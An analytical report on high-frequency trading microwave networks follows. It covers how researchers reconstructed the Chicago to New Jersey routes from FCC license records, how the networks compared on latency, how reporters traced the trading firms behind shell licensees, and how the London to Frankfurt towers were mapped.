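This can't be determined from the tick data or the rain records. The tick data contain no names, so the reactions of every firm on every route are combined in one curve. The routes ran close together and shared some towers, so a storm that cut one would often have cut several. A very small storm might hit only one route, but 83 stations reporting every 15 minutes along a corridor of nearly 1,200 km are too few to detect many such storms.

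A single link is easier to check if its operator reports the timing. During a heat wave in July 2018, Nasdaq told customers that its messages from Carteret were taking 8 microseconds longer than usual to reach Mahwah and 2 microseconds longer to reach Secaucus, according to Data Center Knowledge's *This Heat Wave's So Bad It's Even Slowing Down US Stock Trades* (2018). According to the article, high humidity slowed the radio signals.

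Humid air can't have done that just by slowing the waves, because air delays them by only about 0.05 microseconds in total over the roughly 50 km to Mahwah. More likely, the radios switched to a slower setting that copes better with a weak signal. By the buffering formula Laughlin and colleagues used, a radio that drops from 150 to 75 megabits per second takes about 7 microseconds longer over each 64-byte block. Licenses list the settings a radio may use, but not which one it is using on a given day.

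## The 2020 automated reconstruction

Laughlin and colleagues counted the routes as they stood on one day in 2012 and said little about how their software worked. In 2020, Bhattacherjee and colleagues, a team of five that included Laughlin, described their method step by step and published the code and data. Their program can also rebuild the networks as of any earlier date. For April 1, 2020, it found nine complete networks between the CME's data center in Aurora and Equinix NY4 in Secaucus.

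### From 57 licensees to nine networks

The search starts with everyone who holds a license near Aurora and narrows the list down:

1. Find every license within 10 km of the CME's data center, since a trading network from Chicago has to end near there.
2. Keep licenses with the radio service code MG (Microwave Industrial/Business Pool) and the station class FXO (Operational Fixed), which together pick out businesses' private links between fixed sites. This left 57 licensees.
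3. Drop licensees with fewer than 11 licenses. The data centers are more than 1,100 km apart, so a network with ten towers or fewer would need hops of over 100 km, which the team considered too inefficient. This left 29 licensees.
4. Download all the licenses of those 29, wherever the towers are, and extract the dates, coordinates, heights and frequencies.
5. Keep the links whose licenses were active on the chosen date, meaning that the FCC had granted them and they had not yet expired or been cancelled.
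6. Join links that share a tower.
7. Connect each data center to the towers within 50 km of it by straight fiber segments.
8. Find the fastest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outward from the start, always continuing from the point it can reach soonest, until it gets to the destination.

The last step must account for two speeds, because a signal takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometer through air and 5.0 microseconds through fiber.

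Twenty of the 29 licensees had no complete network to Secaucus on that date. Some were still building or closing down. Others may have had nothing to do with trading, since a utility near Aurora could easily hold 11 microwave licenses.

The program counts a link as working if its license is active and it forms part of a complete chain. Bhattacherjee and colleagues justify this by arguing that towers are expensive and hard to rent, and that a firm has to choose its towers before it files. The FCC's files also contain construction notices, which are more direct evidence, but the program did not collect them. For example, Radyn's *Administration for Microwave License WRCA866* lists an application dated April 30, 2018 and a construction notice dated September 27, 2018. A construction notice is only the licensee's statement that it has built the link, but it is better evidence than the license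 alone.

### Networks the filters could miss

The 10 km search is too narrow for the 50 km fiber allowance. A network whose last tower stood 30 km from Aurora would count as complete under step 7, but step 1 would not find its owner unless the owner held another license within the search area. Missing such a network wouldn't affect a ranking of the fastest networks, because a signal takes 50 microseconds longer to travel 30 km through fiber than through air. A complete list would require a wider search.

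A network that ended in downtown Chicago would also fall outside the circle.

The service code excludes several kinds of license. Common carriers, which sell transmission to the public, have their own code (CF) in the FCC's list. RadioReference's *FCC Radio Service Codes* lists two more codes, LD (for a service that includes the 28 GHz band) and MM (for the 70, 80 and 90 GHz bands). These frequencies are unsuitable for crossing Ohio, but firms used them in New Jersey. *Global Perspective on Low Latency*, a slide deck by Tyc (2018), reported that McKay Brothers had exclusive use of the 28 GHz band for links between the New Jersey exchanges and that all its rivals used the band around 70 to 80 GHz. Tyc co-founded McKay, so the comparison is partly advertising, but the frequencies are easy to check.

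If a network used one of those bands for its last few towers, the program would replace them with fiber and make the network look too slow. If the gap were longer than 50 km, the network would disappear from the results.

The minimum of 11 licenses is much safer. The smallest of the nine networks had 22 towers, and even AB Services, with the fewest hops in 2012, had 18. Some individual hops are close to 100 km. *cISP* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for a faster internet, cites a McKay hop of 96 km from Chicago to Galien, Michigan, near the far side of Lake Michigan. But nobody has built a whole route out of hops that long, so the filter shouldn't remove any complete network whose licenses are all in one name.

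### Five networks within ten microseconds

The table gives the estimated latency from Aurora to Secaucus on April 1, 2020. The estimates include the time signals spend in air and fiber but not the delay the radios add.

| Licensee | Latency (ms) | Behind the leader (microseconds) | Towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Line Networks | 3.96171 | – | 25 |
| Pierce Broadband | 3.96209 | 0.38 | 29 |
| Jefferson Microwave | 3.96597 | 4.26 | 22 |
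| Blueline Comm | 3.96940 | 7.69 | 29 |
| Webline Holdings | 3.97157 | 9.86 | 27 |
| AQ2AT | 4.01101 | 49.30 | 29 |
| Wireless Internetwork | 4.12246 | 160.75 | 33 |
| GTT Americas | 4.24241 | 280.70 | 28 |
| SW Networks | 4.44530 | 483.59 | 74 |

ARRL's *Experiments look to leverage low latency HF* describes New Line as a joint venture of the trading firms Jump and Virtu. New Line's latency was less than 7 microseconds above the 3.955 ms that light needs to travel the geodesic. Light travels about 2 km in 7 microseconds, so New Line's detours and fiber together added no more delay than about 2 km of extra distance would have.

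Its lead over Pierce was much too small to mean anything. A signal covers 76 m of fiber in 0.38 microseconds. The program assumes the fiber runs straight from the last tower to the data center, but a real cable that followed a couple of streets could easily be 76 m longer.

New Line also led on the other two routes. It was 8.1 microseconds ahead of Jefferson to the New York Stock Exchange in Mahwah, and 0.8 microseconds ahead of Webline to Nasdaq in Carteret. Tyc had forecast in 2018 that the three best networks would be within a microsecond of each other by the end of 2019. By distance alone, the forecast was right for Carteret, where New Line, Webline and Jefferson were within 1.0 microsecond of each other, but the top three were 4.3 microseconds apart to Secaucus and 26.6 to Mahwah.

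Only three of the fifteen names from 2012 were still on the list: Jefferson, Webline and SW Networks. The other twelve networks had not necessarily closed, because an owner can move its licenses to another company. The totals of fifteen and nine aren't quite comparable, because Laughlin and colleagues did not require every route to reach the same building.

SW Networks provides a useful check on both programs. In 2012 its route had 77 hops and 150 km of extra distance. The 2020 estimate has 74 towers and is 490 microseconds above the minimum, which corresponds to 147 km. The two separate reconstructions agree on the extra distance to within a few kilometers, and the owner had apparently changed the route little in those eight years. Jefferson, by contrast, had gone from 9 km of extra distance to the equivalent of about 3 km.

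### Radio delay can reverse the order

Jefferson was 4.26 microseconds behind New Line, but it used three fewer towers. Suppose that both networks had the same radios and that each tower added a delay of L microseconds. Then the two would tie when:

3,961.71 + 25 × L = 3,965.97 + 22 × L

L = 4.26 ÷ 3 = 1.42 microseconds

With any longer delay per tower, Jefferson would be faster. By the same calculation, Jefferson is faster than Pierce when the delay is above 0.55 microseconds per tower, and Webline is faster than Blueline when it is above about 1.1 microseconds. The next table gives the latency of the five fastest networks, in milliseconds, for several values of L.

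| Licensee | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Line | 3.9617 | 3.9867 | 4.0117 | 4.2117 |
| Pierce | 3.9621 | 3.9911 | 4.0201 | 4.2521 |
| Jefferson | 3.9660 | 3.9880 | 4.0100 | 4.1860 |
| Blueline | 3.9694 | 3.9984 | 4.0274 | 4.2594 |
| Webline | 3.9716 | 3.9986 | 4.0256 | 4.2416 |

With the 10 microseconds that Laughlin and colleagues assumed for 2012, Jefferson would win by 26 microseconds. Radios had improved a lot by 2020, though, and the published figures fall on both sides of 1.42:

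- In *cISP*, Bhattacherjee and colleagues put the delay at "a few µs" per retransmission.
- everything RF's *This Low Latency Microwave Radio has been built to Support Financial Trading*, an undated product announcement, promises a delay in the "low nanoseconds" per hop from a radio made by Aviat. With radios like that on both networks, New Line would keep nearly all of its lead.

McKay is the firm behind Jefferson, so its latency figures help a little. According to Kilburn (2016), in *Quincy*, McKay's data service took 3.982 ms from Aurora to Carteret in May 2016, measured between racks inside the two data centers. That was less than the 4.03 ms that Laughlin and colleagues had expected of the best networks. Jefferson's 2020 path accounts for 3.928 ms, which leaves 54 microseconds. That is at most 2.5 microseconds for each of roughly 22 towers, since the 2016 path was probably longer than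 the 2020 one.

The service's March 2021 announcement, in Quincy Data's *Publications & Media*, gives a time of less than 4 ms from Aurora to NY4. If the signals followed Jefferson's 2020 path, the radios added less than 34 microseconds in total, or about 1.5 microseconds per tower. So even the operator's own figure gives only an upper limit on the delay, and that limit is almost the same as the tipping point.

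Bhattacherjee and colleagues also got access to one of the fastest networks in the corridor, whose operator they don't name, on eleven Saturdays between November 2019 and October 2020. A small packet always took 7.7 ms to go to New Jersey and back. They give the distance as 1,139.5 km, which would fit a start in downtown Chicago rather than Aurora. Light needs 7.60 ms for that round trip, but from Aurora, 1,186 km away, it would need 7.91 ms, which is longer than the packet took. Allowing for rounding, the network took 24 to 74 microseconds longer than light each way, or about 1 to 3 microseconds per tower if it had 25 towers and the radios caused all of the delay.

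The licenses therefore can't show whether New Line or Jefferson was faster in April 2020. They do show that both were among a handful of networks close to the physical limit, and no plausible radio would have made SW Networks fast enough to join that group.

### Replaying the race year by year

Because each license has a grant date and an end date, the program can draw the network as it was on any chosen day. Bhattacherjee and colleagues did this for January 1 of each year from 2013 to 2019, and for April 1, 2020. Over that time, the best estimated latency to Secaucus fell from 4.00 ms to 3.962 ms, equivalent to shortening the route by 11 km.

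National Tower Company was not among the fifteen licensees of 2012. It collected licenses quickly in 2013 and completed a path to Secaucus, then shortened the path through 2014 and 2015. Its license count grew only slightly in 2014, but the individual records include both new grants and cancellations, so it was apparently replacing towers with better ones. It cancelled 71 licenses in 2017 and 2018, leaving no network.

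New Line received 55 licenses in 2015. By January 1, 2016, it had 95 active licenses and a complete route, and by 2018 it had the shortest path. Pierce completed its route only in 2020 but quickly ranked among the fastest networks, with far fewer licenses than the other three surviving networks that the team tracked. The number of licenses is therefore a poor guide to speed. New Line used many of its licenses for parallel paths, which don't make its fastest path any faster.

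The maps also contain links that don't seem to belong. New Line had one isolated hop south of its main route and a detour near Sunbury, Pennsylvania. Bhattacherjee and colleagues suggest that another company may have filed for the connecting links, that the links may have served a local customer, or that New Line may have been partway through building a new route. Mapping the network at later dates could test the last explanation, because a route under construction should eventually join up.

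A replay shows changes in the path but not in the equipment. A-Team Insight's *McKay Brothers Builds Out Low Latency Microwave Connectivity* reported that McKay planned to reduce latency between Aurora and Secaucus to below 8.05 ms during 2014, a figure that must be for the round trip. McKay planned to do this by straightening its routes and installing faster radios, but only the straightening would affect the program's estimate.

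The dates are also approximate. A firm may hold a license for months before the link works, or keep one after switching the link off. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQWD279* gives two end dates for a Webline license, an expiry on July 22, 2025 and a cancellation on September 27, but Webline may have stopped transmitting on some other day.

### Why a slower network might survive

Webline was 10 microseconds slower than New Line to Secaucus and 117 slower to Mahwah, yet it stayed in business while National Tower closed. Bhattacherjee and colleagues suspected that Webline was selling reliability. New Line might win on a clear day and lose in a storm. They acknowledged that this was partly speculation, but the licenses fit it well:

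| | New Line | Webline |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate path availability, Aurora to Secaucus | 54% | 85% |
| Alternate path availability, Aurora to Mahwah | 58% | 92% |
| Alternate path availability, Aurora to Carteret | 30% | 80% |
| Median hop | 48.5 km | 36 km |
| Main band on the fastest path to Secaucus | 11 GHz | 6 GHz |

Signals weaken less over shorter hops, and rain weakens 6 GHz signals less than 11 GHz ones. More than 94% of the frequencies on Webline's fastest path were below 7 GHz. New Line had a little protection against rain, since at least 18% of the frequencies on its alternate paths were in the 6 GHz band. The median hop length is calculated over all paths within 5% of the minimum latency.

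Alternate path availability is the share of links that a network can lose while its latency stays within 5% of the minimum, a margin of 198 microseconds for Secaucus. The definition doesn't make clear whether the links fail one at a time or all together. One at a time seems more likely, because New Line's 54% is 13 of its 24 hops, Webline's 85% is 22 of 26, and Pierce's 7% is 2 of 28, but Jefferson's 73% doesn't match any whole number of its 21 hops. If the measure does remove links one at a time, it overstates every network's resilience, because a storm can take out several neighboring hops at once.

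The five other networks all scored 0%. GTT and SW Networks were more than 5% above the minimum even with every link working, so they would have scored zero however many spare links they had. Blueline, AQ2AT and Wireless Internetwork were within the 5% limit, so their zeros do mean they had no good way around a broken link.

Pierce's score is surprisingly low for such a fast network. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WSJM988*, which covers a Pierce license from August 2025, lists a contact address that belongs to McKay Brothers. One of Jefferson's contact addresses also belongs to McKay. If McKay was already behind both networks in 2020, it could have used Pierce as its fast line in good weather and Jefferson as the backup. The program scores each licensee separately, so it would not give the pair any credit for this arrangement.

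Some of Webline's lag to Mahwah may not be real, either. If Webline used one of the high-frequency bands for the last stretch, the program would have assumed that stretch was fiber, which is slower.

There is better evidence that backup paths mattered to the corridor as a whole. In 72 hours of Saturday tests by Bhattacherjee and colleagues, weather badly degraded their single link for 12 hours, and it was down for maintenance or other reasons for 4 more. The link had no error correction, which made it more fragile than a commercial link. They then examined three weeks of tick data from March 2019 and found that in every 15-minute interval, the main reaction in Secaucus came within 4.3 ms of the event in Aurora. At least one radio network must therefore have been working throughout, including on two days with worse weather than in those 12 hours.

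Wind and rain slowed the reactions, but only by tens of microseconds. In 2011 and 2012, according to Shkilko and Sokolov, bad weather had slowed traders by 2 ms, about the delay from falling back on fiber. A few tens of microseconds is closer to the delay from switching to a longer radio path or adding error correction. But the correlation with weather was weak (0.24 for wind and 0.16 for rain), and tick data can't show whether Webline was the network that stayed up.

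### Four blind spots

Bhattacherjee and colleagues list four weaknesses of their method. It can't detect links in bands that need no license. It leaves out the connections inside the data centers, which they think matter little because traders in most of the buildings can connect to any of the networks. It ignores the radios' delay. And if several companies file for one network, it counts each company's filings as a separate network.

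Filing a route under several names could keep the network out of the ranking entirely. Thought Transmissions' 2012 route was filed under three names. If the same thing happened in 2020, the first search would find only the company with a license near Aurora. The program would then download only that company's towers, fail to reach New Jersey, and leave out the network. If a firm divided a 25-tower route evenly among three companies, step 3 would probably remove them before that point, because each would hold only eight or nine licenses.

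Registering two more companies can defeat a method that finds every complete network licensed under one name. Joining all links that share a tower, regardless of who holds the licenses, would produce routes that nobody operates, because rival networks often rent space on the same towers. Bhattacherjee and colleagues propose identifying the owners first, or looking for pairs of licensees whose combined links form a complete network. Where a license gives the call sign of the receiving station, following the call signs might also work, because each one identifies a particular license, not just a tower.

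### Use of the code since 2020

The team's later work draws on the results. *A project outcomes report*, Laughlin's blog post on the project's research grant, reprints the table of nine networks and the maps of New Line in 2016 and 2020. There is no sign of a newer ranking, or of anyone outside the group running the code for another year or corridor.

The 2020 ranking is certainly out of date. New Line received a license for new links in Pennsylvania on March 23, 2026 (Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WSMD763*) and another for a link in Chicago two days later (Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WSME995*). A few new licenses aren't enough to tell who is ahead now, but the owner is evidently still spending money on the network.

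Anyone who reran the program today would also have to correct the dates. Once a license has been renewed after ten years, its main record may give only the new grant date, as Radyn's entry for Webline's license WQUV994 seems to. The program would then leave the link out of a map of January 2020. The original team mostly avoided this problem because the first trading licenses in the corridor were less than ten years old when they collected their data. Taking the first grant date from each license's filing history would fix the problem, and the same history would supply the construction notices.

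## Finding the firms behind the shell companies

Bhattacherjee and colleagues could rank New Line ahead of Pierce without knowing who owned either network. License records are much less helpful for identifying the owners, because any company with a mailing address can be the licensee.

Reporters, bloggers and rival traders identified many of the owners anyway, usually by combining the licenses with other records. Some of their conclusions are much better supported than others.

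### The tower at the end of *Flash Boys*

Michael Lewis's *Flash Boys* (2014), a popular book about high-frequency trading, ends at a microwave tower in Pennsylvania numbered 1215095. Lewis writes that somebody applied in July 2012 to send a microwave signal from it, and leaves readers to find out who.

Themis Trading's *1215095* (2014), a blog post by a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, answered on April 7, 2014, by naming Tradeworx, a trading firm in Red Bank, New Jersey, and Manoj Narang, who ran it. This was awkward for Narang, who had just spent a week defending high-frequency trading on television, and for Tradeworx, which had supplied US regulators with their market-monitoring system.

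The argument has several links, and the license records confirm only the first three:

1. **The number belongs to a tower in Potter Township, Pennsylvania.** Confirmed. The coordinates in the blog post match those in Radyn's *Locations for Microwave License WQPR883* to the last digit. Themis calls 1215095 a license number, but it is the registration number of the structure.
2. **Converge Towers LLC had a license to transmit from it.** Confirmed by Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQPR883*.
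3. **The contact was Elizabeth Kim, at 770 Broadway in New York.** Confirmed by the same record.
4. **Kim worked for Thesys Technologies.** Not in the license. Themis cites no document for it, though it does point readers to the comments under another blog post.
5. **Thesys was an affiliate of Tradeworx.** Also not in the license, but Themis presents it as common knowledge, and it would be easy to check.
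6. **Converge was a subsidiary of the broker Cantor Fitzgerald.** Not in the license either. Themis states it as fact but cites no document, and only guesses at a partnership between Cantor and Thesys.

The fourth link is the weak one, because Elizabeth Kim is a common name and her email address on the license, at convergetowers.com, doesn't identify another employer. Themis offers some separate support, citing a 2012 *New York Times* article for the claim that Tradeworx sold other firms access to microwave towers. The license doesn't prove that Tradeworx was behind Converge, though it probably was.

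Themis then concludes, without enough evidence, that Tradeworx owned the tower. Converge's license permits it to transmit but doesn't make it the owner, and many networks rent space on other companies' towers. According to the FCC's instructions for registering a tower, the owner normally files the registration, which doesn't give anyone permission to transmit. An example of an ownership record is Cell Tower Finder's *FCC Tower #1300969*, which lists World Class Wireless as the owner of a 146 m structure about 40 km north of the *Flash Boys* tower.

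Themis also writes that the tower was sending stock quotes faster than Spread Networks' cable could. Converge certainly planned a long network. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQPR903* lists the same contact for hops in Illinois and Indiana, and Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQPR853* lists that contact for Ohio. But according to Laughlin and colleagues, Converge was one of the companies that had licensed only part of a route by September 1, 2012.

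The tower was also an odd stop on a fast route. The license allows two beams from it, one running 39 km almost due west and the other 9.8 km almost due north, according to Radyn's *Path 2 of Microwave License WQPR883*. A signal arriving from the west would have to turn by nearly 100°. It would travel 9.8 km farther than on a direct hop between the two outer sites, adding 33 microseconds. The tower stands 360 m higher than the northern site, so Converge may have needed it to get over a ridge.

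### A field, a generator and two small antennas

The second case began with the purchase of 31 acres of empty land across the road from the CME's data center in Aurora. In May 2017 the Bloomberg reporter Louis wrote that somebody had paid $14 million for it, about twice the going rate. Nine months later, it held only a pole with two antennas and some supporting equipment.

*Shortwave Trading*, by the engineer Van Valzah (2018), includes a photograph of the site taken on December 28, 2016, about four months before the Bloomberg story. It shows a diesel generator and a microwave link to the nearby towers. MacKenzie explains that the antennas revealed the site's purpose because they pointed slightly upward, toward dishes on a taller tower.

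County records listed the buyer as World Class Wireless, also one of the fifteen licensees of 2012. Louis identified it as an affiliate of Jump Trading, which declined to comment. A joint venture between World Class and a unit of the trading firm KCG held the license for the dishes, and Virtu was about to take over KCG. Two years later, Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Gazillion-Dollar Standoff Over Two High-Frequency Trading Towers* identified the venture as New Line Networks, owned by Jump and Virtu.

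How much of this could an outsider have worked out from a desk? The connection to Jump is fairly easy to find:

| | Jump Trading | World Class Wireless | New Line Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 600 West Chicago Avenue, Suite 600 | Same building, Suites 610 and 840 | Same building, Suite 840 |
| Phone | 312-205-8900 | 312-244-3402 and 312-205-8630 | 312-244-3406 |
| Email | – | legal@wcwtech.com | legal@wcwtech.com |

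Jump's details come from FINRA's *BrokerCheck Report*, a public file on registered brokers. The other details come from Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQOV248* and *Overview for Microwave License WQXP454*. New Line and World Class shared a suite and a mailbox, so they were almost certainly run from the same office. The evidence linking World Class to Jump is a little weaker. They had offices in the same building, and one of World Class's phone numbers starts with the same six digits as Jump's.

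None of these details leads to KCG or Virtu, so someone who relied on them would have missed half of the venture and concluded that New Line belonged to Jump alone.

The network could also have been discovered without the field. The FCC granted New Line a license in August 2014, according to Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQUL202*, about two years before World Class bought the land. The purchase added a deed and a strange sight by the roadside, and these brought reporters to a network that was already in the database.

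### The contest for the last few hundred meters

Every message from the CME first had to go through a fiber cable to an antenna. The exchange did not let the firms put dishes on its roof, so they used towers several hundred meters away. Van Valzah measured the fiber path to the towers as 1,394 feet (425 m) and the radio path from the field as 1,035 feet (315 m):

- fiber: 425 m ÷ (0.66 × 299.8 m per microsecond) ≈ 2.15 microseconds
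- radio: 315 m ÷ 299.8 m per microsecond ≈ 1.05 microseconds
- saving: about 1.1 microseconds

Van Valzah rounds this to one microsecond. The signal still had to cross the road by cable, which would reduce the saving by one or two tenths of a microsecond.

Jump was not the first to look for a closer site. Louis pieced together the early moves from county and FCC records, and later reports fill in the rest:

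- **October 2015:** McKay Brothers leased land diagonally opposite the data center, under the name Pierce Broadband.
- **November 2015:** Webline received a license for equipment on a utility pole just outside the data center.
- **2016:** World Class bought the field.
- **April 2017:** The county allowed McKay to build a 350-foot tower up to 600 feet closer than its existing site. McKay's co-founder Tyc said it might never build it.
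- **September 2018:** CyrusOne, which had bought the data center from the CME, announced that it had finished a 350-foot tower of its own right beside the building. Sverdlik (2018), in *CyrusOne Erects Tower for Wireless Access to CME Data Center*, reported that the cabling would equalize the distance for every customer on the tower.
- **Spring 2019:** FCC records showed that Jefferson, New Line and Webline had licenses for CyrusOne's tower, according to Baker and Miller of Bloomberg.

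MacKenzie says the other two competitors had to build their own uplinks once Jump had one. CyrusOne's tower then made all those sites less valuable, because it was at least 30 m closer than any of them and open to anyone who paid the rent. Jump's advantage from the field therefore lasted at most about three years.

### Why pay $14 million for a microsecond?

The price of the field was high even for these networks. Laughlin and colleagues estimated a cost of $250,000 per hop, so World Class's entire 30-hop route of 2012 would have cost $7.5 million to build, about half the price of the field.

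But the fastest firm takes most of the profit from a price change. In the 2020 ranking by Bhattacherjee and colleagues, the three fastest firms to Nasdaq were within a microsecond of each other, so losing one microsecond in Aurora could have moved a firm from first to third.

Saving the same microsecond anywhere else would also have been hard. On the long route, one microsecond is 300 m, and New Line's path was already within about 5 microseconds of the minimum. Shortening it further meant finding better towers in several states. A shorter cable in Aurora, by contrast, speeds up every message in or out of the CME, whichever New Jersey exchange is at the other end.

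The $14 million also overstates what Jump paid for speed. MacKenzie heard that Jump intended to resell all of the field except the small part it needed for antennas. The price shows that Jump expected the microsecond to be worth millions of dollars, but not whether Jump earned that money back.

### How good are the clues?

The table ranks the clues from these cases, starting with the strongest.

| Clue | Example | What it supports |
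|---|---|---|
| The owner's own statement | DRW advertises a network from Aurora to New Jersey | Near proof that DRW runs a network, but the statement may not name the shell company |
| Reported joint venture | New Line, owned by Jump and Virtu | Strong if the reporter had good sources, and the only clue here that led to Virtu |
| Land deed or lease | World Class's field, Pierce's lease | Near proof of who holds the land, but that may be another shell company |
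| Email address at the parent firm | McKay addresses on Jefferson and Pierce licenses | Strong, because the parent firm controls who gets an address |
| Same suite and mailbox | New Line and World Class | Strong evidence of a shared office, but not of who pays for it |
| Named contact | Elizabeth Kim | Moderate, and only with separate evidence of the person's employer |
| Same building | World Class and Jump | Weak, since an office building can have many tenants |
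| Same law firm | National Tower Company II's outside lawyers | Very weak |

Lawyers are a poor clue because a firm that specializes in radio licensing often works for competitors. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQXP815* lists a lawyer at Hogan Lovells as National Tower Company II's contact, which is little evidence of who owned the company. A shared law firm could even be misleading, since a single firm filed the Shortwave Modernization Coalition's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023) for DRW, Jump, Virtu and several of their rivals.

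Clues are much more convincing when they come from different sources. Fifty licenses with the same contact details count as one clue, because somebody probably copied the details from one form to the next. McKay's lease under the name Pierce Broadband and the McKay email address on a later Pierce license are two separate clues, and together they make it very likely that McKay was behind both Pierce and Jefferson in 2020.

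Four of the five fastest names in the 2020 ranking came from three groups: Jump and Virtu (New Line), McKay (Pierce and Jefferson) and DRW (Webline). MacKenzie counted 17 links built since 2010 but also found only three competitors left in 2019. Knowing who owns a network still doesn't reveal everyone who uses it. McKay, for example, leases access to traders, and two trading firms, IMC and Tower Research, held minority stakes in it.

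### A client nobody could identify

These clues work poorly when the licensee is a real company with other business. Scientel builds wireless networks for cities and emergency services, and it also had FCC licenses for links between Aurora and New Jersey. In 2018 it got permission for a 195-foot tower about 1,000 feet from CyrusOne's. CyrusOne sued to stop the new tower, arguing that it would block CyrusOne's signals.

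In court filings from a separate lawsuit against a former employee, Scientel listed a file called "Aurora to NY4 Link Data" and described another as a cost estimate for one of its largest financial clients, which it did not name. Industry sources suggested to Bloomberg Businessweek that the client was Citadel, but the magazine had no document to support this, and Citadel did not respond. Scientel's president later told Baker and Miller that the tower would eventually serve traders but declined to say which ones.

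The dispute ended in May 2019 with a settlement on private terms, according to *CyrusOne and Scientel Settle Legal Battle Over Tower for Trading Data* (Baker, 2019). Scientel's address, lawyers and staff pointed only to Scientel itself, so identifying its client would have required a contract, a payment or an insider willing to talk.

### Why the researchers kept the shell names

Bhattacherjee and colleagues knew that license details and press reports linked Jefferson, Pierce and Webline to well-known network operators. They used the names on the licenses anyway, because they could not find such information for every network, and some of it was hard to verify.

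That choice was sensible for a study of speed. Naming the wrong owner would not have changed any latency, but would have put an error about a real company into an otherwise checkable dataset. Naming only the owners that were certain would have produced a list that mixed firms with shell companies. The drawback is that McKay appears twice in the ranking, as Pierce and as Jefferson, which makes the two look like competitors.

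Van Valzah knew who owned some of the antennas he had photographed but left the names out because he did not want to anger potential employers.

### The ends of the route

A search of the licenses could start at the few buildings where the exchanges kept their computers, because every competing firm had to reach them. A firm had no control over those locations, although it could choose its company name, its lawyers and, within limits, its towers.

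Some licensees did not try to disguise the ends of their networks. Radyn's *Locations for Microwave License WRCL929* lists a site called "CME" at 2905 Diehl Road in Aurora, and Radyn's *Locations for Microwave License WQVI684* lists sites called "Secaucus" and "NASDAQ Tower". Code names would have hidden very little, because the coordinates were on the same form.

Competition made the ends of the networks even easier to find. Each firm wanted its antenna as close to the data center as possible, so the secretive firms put theirs on poles along the same road, and later on the same tower.

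The firms could not easily move, either. *High-frequency flap over CME's Aurora data centre* (2023) reports that when the CME considered closing the Aurora site, local trading firms objected, having spent large sums on their connections. The site was still handling trillions of dollars of trading a day when it went down for ten hours in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025). New Line applied to renew one of its licenses in April 2026, and the FCC approved it, according to Radyn's *Administration for Microwave License WQXV536*.

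## Mapping the London to Frankfurt networks from scattered records

Europe's busiest route for trading data runs from Slough and Basildon, on either side of London, to the Equinix FR2 data center in Frankfurt, which houses the futures exchange Eurex. A chain of towers along this route has to cross England, Belgium and Germany, and sometimes a corner of France. Each country licenses its own radio links, so the records are scattered, whereas everyone who mapped the American networks could start from a single database.

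Alexandre Laumonier, an anthropologist who blogs as Sniper in Mahwah, mapped much of the western half of the London to Frankfurt route in 2014. He used regulators' files where he could get them. For the rest, he visited towers, photographed the dishes and talked to people in the industry, including some who worked for the firms' competitors.

### The Houtem tower

Houtem is a Belgian village near the French border. The US Army put up a 243 m tower there in the 1970s, and Belgium acquired it in 2006. On December 18, 2012, the Belgian finance ministry auctioned the tower in the nearby town of Veurne.

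Laumonier describes the sale of the tower in *HFT in my backyard*. Bidding opened at €255,000, and the government would have been very happy with €400,000. Five potential buyers came, including a representative of Jump Trading and a law firm that was probably acting for a competitor. The price reached €700,000 after half an hour. After three and a half hours, Jump had bought the tower for €5 million. The tower still needed about $1 million of repairs.

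This account comes mainly from one person who attended, because the auctioneer had retired and officials refused to share his phone number. Some details are doubtful, such as what the auctioneer muttered in the bathroom during a break. The date and prices are easier to believe because a government sale produces paperwork.

It's less clear why Jump paid so much. Its hop across the English Channel was 87.8 km long and used a frequency of about 7.45 GHz. The tower-height formula used for the American hops gives the height that both ends need above the sea:

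height ≈ 8.7 × √(87.8/7.45) + 87.8²/(50 × 4/3) ≈ 30 + 116 = 146 m

On the English side, the firms mostly used two old towers at Swingate, on the cliffs near Dover, where the ground is about 141 m above sea level. Houtem's tower was therefore nearly 100 m taller than the hop required in normal conditions. The spare height would help on days when the air bent the beam less than usual. With no bending at all (K = 1), both ends would need 184 m.

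Most of Jump's rivals crossed to Swingate from dishes on the Tour du Reuze, a building in Dunkirk. Laumonier points out that a tower's reach grows only with the square root of its height, so doubling the height adds 41% to the reach. He found nobody who understood the price Jump paid for its tower. Jump may have paid it because the owner could decide who else used the tower. Right after the sale, a losing bidder asked Jump whether they could come to an arrangement.

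The tower had two dishes at the top when Bloomberg reported on it in the summer of 2014. Laumonier photographed three there in early September, so Jump had added one within about two months. He also walked in through doors that a workman had left open and found the emergency stop button for the equipment, which he didn't touch.

Jump had two paths from Houtem to England, one through Swingate to Slough and the other through Ramsgate to Basildon. A relay station needs a dish facing each way, so two dishes are enough for only one of these paths. The third dish may have served the second path, or it could have been an extra receiver for the first. Engineers often add extra receivers on sea crossings, where reflections off the water can weaken the signal.

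### Across Belgium, one dossier at a time

Laumonier complained of "a distinct lack of transparency" at the Belgian radio regulators. But he did find dossiers on individual sites, and they allowed him to piece together parts of Jump's chain. From west to east, it included:

- **Houtem:** Jump's own tower.
- **Flobecq:** another former US Army tower, which Jump shared with the Dutch trading firms Optiver and Flow Traders.
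- **Wavre:** a 250 m tower near Brussels that belongs to the broadcaster RTBF. Jump had three large dishes there.
- **Hannut:** a tower Jump shared with Optiver. Comparing two documents showed that Jump had added a third dish between February 2012 and February 2013.
- **Liège:** a tower with only Jump's dishes. Vigilant Global, the network company of the trading firm DRW, and McKay Brothers both had sites within 1.07 km.

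At Wavre, two of the dishes pointed east to Hannut. Laumonier could not tell whether the third pointed to Flobecq or to Oostvleteren, a site much closer to the coast. The two sites are within about ten degrees of each other as seen from Wavre, a difference that is hard to judge from the foot of a tower. Flobecq is much more likely because it is only about 60 km away. Oostvleteren is about 130 km away, and by the same formula a hop that long would need antennas 290 m up at both ends.

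The Wavre tower also shows that a visit can reveal an outage no license would have recorded. On May 24, 2014, arsonists started a fire that badly damaged the tower. RTBF quickly put up a temporary mast for its broadcasting and mobile phone antennas, but at 50 m it was too low for Jump, whose dishes stayed on the old tower with their cables burned. The dishes had new cables by early September.

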